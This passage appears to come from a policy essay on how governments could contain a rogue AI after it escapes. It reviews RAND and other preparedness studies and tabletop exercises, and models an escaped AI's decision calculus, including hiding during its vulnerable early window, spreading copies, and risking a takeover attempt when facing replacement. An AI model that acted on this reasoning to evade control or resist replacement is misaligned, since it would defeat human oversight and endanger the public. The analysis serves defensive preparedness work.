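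How much harder the AI becomes to stop depends on how capable it is and how deeply it has embedded itself in other systems. A weak AI with no foothold is a nuisance, while weak agents that have spread widely are hard to eradicate because there are so many. A very capable AI that has just escaped still depends briefly on computers that people can identify, and this period is probably the best opportunity to stop it. A careful adversary would know this and try to stay hidden during that time.

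### How prepared governments are

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early assessment of the United States government, examines whether federal agencies could detect and respond to a set of plausible scenarios. In the loss-of-control scenario, an AI has made its developer's research ten times faster, and tests suggest it may soon be able to break out of the company's systems. Its testers don't believe they could tell if it were lying about its intentions. Some employees are alarmed but don't know which official to contact.

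Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, including a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, inspectors based inside AI companies, and regular drills. They also wanted the government to decide in advance what would trigger each emergency plan. The government's National Preparedness Report didn't mention AI risks.

A year later, RAND Europe's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) still found gaps at every stage. Experts didn't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. AI companies' safety frameworks had no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Ordinary cybersecurity tools were essential but might not be enough, and containment could fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

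New laws have improved reporting more than response. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* notes that California, New York and the European Union all require companies to report AI incidents, but no American federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would help with systems that developers still control. China included AI security incidents in its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This suggests that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that they could end such an emergency.

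### RAND's study of last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered how people could respond to an AI that had already spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. He chose three options that could have a global effect and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice, and asked what would have to be true for each to work.

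- **Nuclear explosions high above the Earth:** These would produce electromagnetic pulses intended to disable electronics. It is very uncertain how well this would work, and it could cripple the power and communications that people need to keep fighting. Other nuclear states might also think they were under attack.
- **Shutting down the internet:** This could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to work together. But it would be extremely difficult to do completely, it would disrupt essential services, and the AI would still have to be removed afterwards.
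- **Specialised AI tools:** Some would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and others would hunt it down and delete it. Nobody has built such tools for this purpose, and they might themselves get out of control.

Vermeer thinks the AI tools are relatively more promising. AIs built to hunt the rogue AI could have whole data centres to themselves, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from many scattered machines. But people might have to give a hunter a lot of independence for it to win, and limits meant to keep it safe could make it lose. Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly after containment, because they don't immediately cut off what the rogue AI depends on.

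Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that preventing that spread is therefore extremely important. He also thinks governments that had planned together beforehand would have better options than any country acting alone.

His study gives good reason to doubt that a late response would work, but little evidence about an early one, because he assumed that the AI had already spread or soon would. He also deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter the AI or negotiate with it.

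The agreement among these studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because few people work on the subject. Vermeer led RAND's extinction study and helped write RAND's report on the exercises described below. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on his work.

### Exercises with officials

RAND has also tested how people would respond, in a series of exercises called "Day After". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario about rogue AI, held over two months from spring 2025. The participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth run was an official.

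In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the government learns that AI agents carried out the attack by themselves. By then the agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the response in the second. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

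Once they knew about the AI, every group wanted to attack it, and they discussed options ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. But they didn't know how best to do so, and they lacked a good way to shut down only the dangerous machines. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so far. Their pessimism was partly a result of RAND's scenario, which gave them no chance to act while the AI was still in one place.

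Every group also wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. The channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 could serve that purpose, if it works in a crisis. In every run, at least some participants wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefence, even though they had just imagined losing control of AI.

The exercises are poor evidence of how quickly a government would decide. Smith and colleagues report no decision times, and RAND set the one-week gap between the two halves. The participants also had no preparation and knew that nobody was really dying.

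RAND and its partners later ran similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Nobody had agreed in advance what would count as a national crisis, so the officials spent time debating whether they faced one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

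Deciding when to declare an emergency could become harder. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies build AI into more of the economy. Governments can't treat every such incident as an emergency, but *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* points out that they have to escalate early enough for containment to work. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that international organisations could avoid slow negotiations by preparing their own crisis procedures and using them without waiting for states to agree. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its existing arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

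### What decides the outcome

A developer can switch off an AI that runs only on its own computers. Once the AI has copies elsewhere, people have to remove every copy that could start again. Suppose they have a 99.9% chance of removing any given copy. With ten copies, they have a 99% chance of removing them all. If the copies double every day, a week's delay leaves 1,280 of them, and the chance falls to 28%. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because a method that finds one copy will often find others, and capable models need powerful computers, which limits where they can run.

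Governments may also hesitate because the economy depends on the systems they would have to shut down. Suppose a takeover would do 100 units of harm, a shutdown would do 5, and the shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing a takeover that would otherwise happen. The shutdown is worth ordering if the chance of a takeover is above 10%. If greater dependence on AI raised the harm from a shutdown to 20, the chance would have to be above 40%, and few governments would be that sure in the first week. If preparation reduced the harm to 1, anything above 2% would be enough. Gruetzemacher wants governments to secure supplies of food, medicine and electricity in advance, so that leaders would be willing to use drastic measures.

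In the European exercises, acting against the developer was difficult partly because the state had funded and publicly supported it. Taking action meant admitting a failure and damaging a valuable national asset.

An attack may weaken people's ability to respond to it. Participants in one of RAND's American exercises realised that the AI had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need another way to talk to companies and allies. Investigators may also depend on AI to understand what happened, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face, which would be a serious mistake if that AI were trying to hide something.

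Even a complete victory over one system may not last if rivals soon have another like it. Halfway through the European exercises, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. It was "open-weight", so anyone could download and run it. The officials could pressure the first developer, but this gave them little control over the new model.

Success also depends on whether people can repair the cause. Suppose developers build ten powerful models over the next two years, and each has an independent 10% chance of having the same dangerous aims as the one that failed. The chance that at least one does is 65%. If every developer adopts a repair that lowers the risk per model to 2%, the chance falls to 18%. If only one of five equally productive developers adopts it, the chance is still 59%. A developer that finds a repair and keeps it secret therefore lowers the overall risk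 only slightly, and withdrawing the original model without finding the cause leaves the chance for the ten new models at 65%.

### Three results of a failed attempt

After a failed attempt, the adversary might be removed for good, delayed, or removed but followed by a later system that poses the same danger. How cautious it is before an attempt depends on which outcome it expects and how much it cares about its successors.

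The table uses the earlier threshold model. Success is worth 100 to the adversary and holding off is worth 40.

| Expected result of a failure | Value of a failure to the adversary | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removed for good, with no similar successor | 0 | 40% |
| Delayed, with its prospects reduced by a quarter | 30 | 14% |
| Removed, but the danger returns; it cares only about its own survival | 0 | 40% |
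| Removed, but the danger returns; it values a successor's success as much as its own, and gives that a 30% chance | 30 | 14% |
| The same, but people learn enough from the failure to reduce the successor's chance to 10% | 10 | 33% |

**Permanent removal** gives the adversary the strongest reason to be careful, but people may not know when they have achieved it. Suppose a copy has a 50% chance of surviving a failed attempt, and a surviving copy has a 10% chance of revealing itself each month. After a year with no sign of it, the chance that a copy survives falls to 22%. If a more patient copy has only a 1% chance of revealing itself each month, the chance that it survives is still 47% after a year. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a patient adversary is gone. Gruetzemacher notes that people could be nearly certain of removing the AI by replacing the affected computers and networks,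 but he doubts they would do this except after a disaster that nearly caused human extinction.

A response that only delays the adversary leaves it able to try again, so failing is much less dangerous for it. The delay still gives people time, which could be decisive if they use it to find the remaining copies of the AI or protect the systems it would need. But if they spend a year arguing about who was to blame while the AI quietly prepares, the delay may help the AI more than it helps them.

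**The danger returning in a later system** is probably the most likely of the three outcomes after an incident like those of 2026, because developers can withdraw a model quickly but want to keep building new ones. This is as bad as permanent removal for an AI that cares only about its own survival. It may be little worse than a delay for an AI that expects its successor to share its goals, unless the response also affects the successor.

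However, an AI can't be sure what its successor will want. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that a misaligned AI would have to solve its own alignment problem in secret to make sure the next system shared its goals. If it thought this was too difficult, it might try to escape instead. In the table's fourth row, an AI that saw only a one-in-three chance that a winning successor would share its goals would value a failure at 10 rather than 30, so it would need a 33% chance of success instead of 14%.

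Some defences work against an AI's successors even if nobody fixes the underlying cause. Gruetzemacher suggests, for example, that robots should stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation, and that people should always be able to shut down power stations by hand. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses an optimistic RAND paper which claims that practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. If that is right, the same safeguards would help against AIs that a hostile state or a single company used to seize power. Putting them in place would be a huge undertaking, though, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that it isn't clear which organisation could manage it. Physical safeguards also do less to stop an AI from persuading people to help it.

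Gruetzemacher expects such preparations to deter an AI as well as help defeat it, because they make a takeover harder to plan and a drastic response more credible. But deterrence depends on what the AI believes, and an AI that has read the published studies would know that many experts doubt governments could remove it once it had spread. That gives it a reason to risk an attempt if it can spread. Preparation also won't deter every AI, since one that expects its developer to replace it soon may take the risk anyway.
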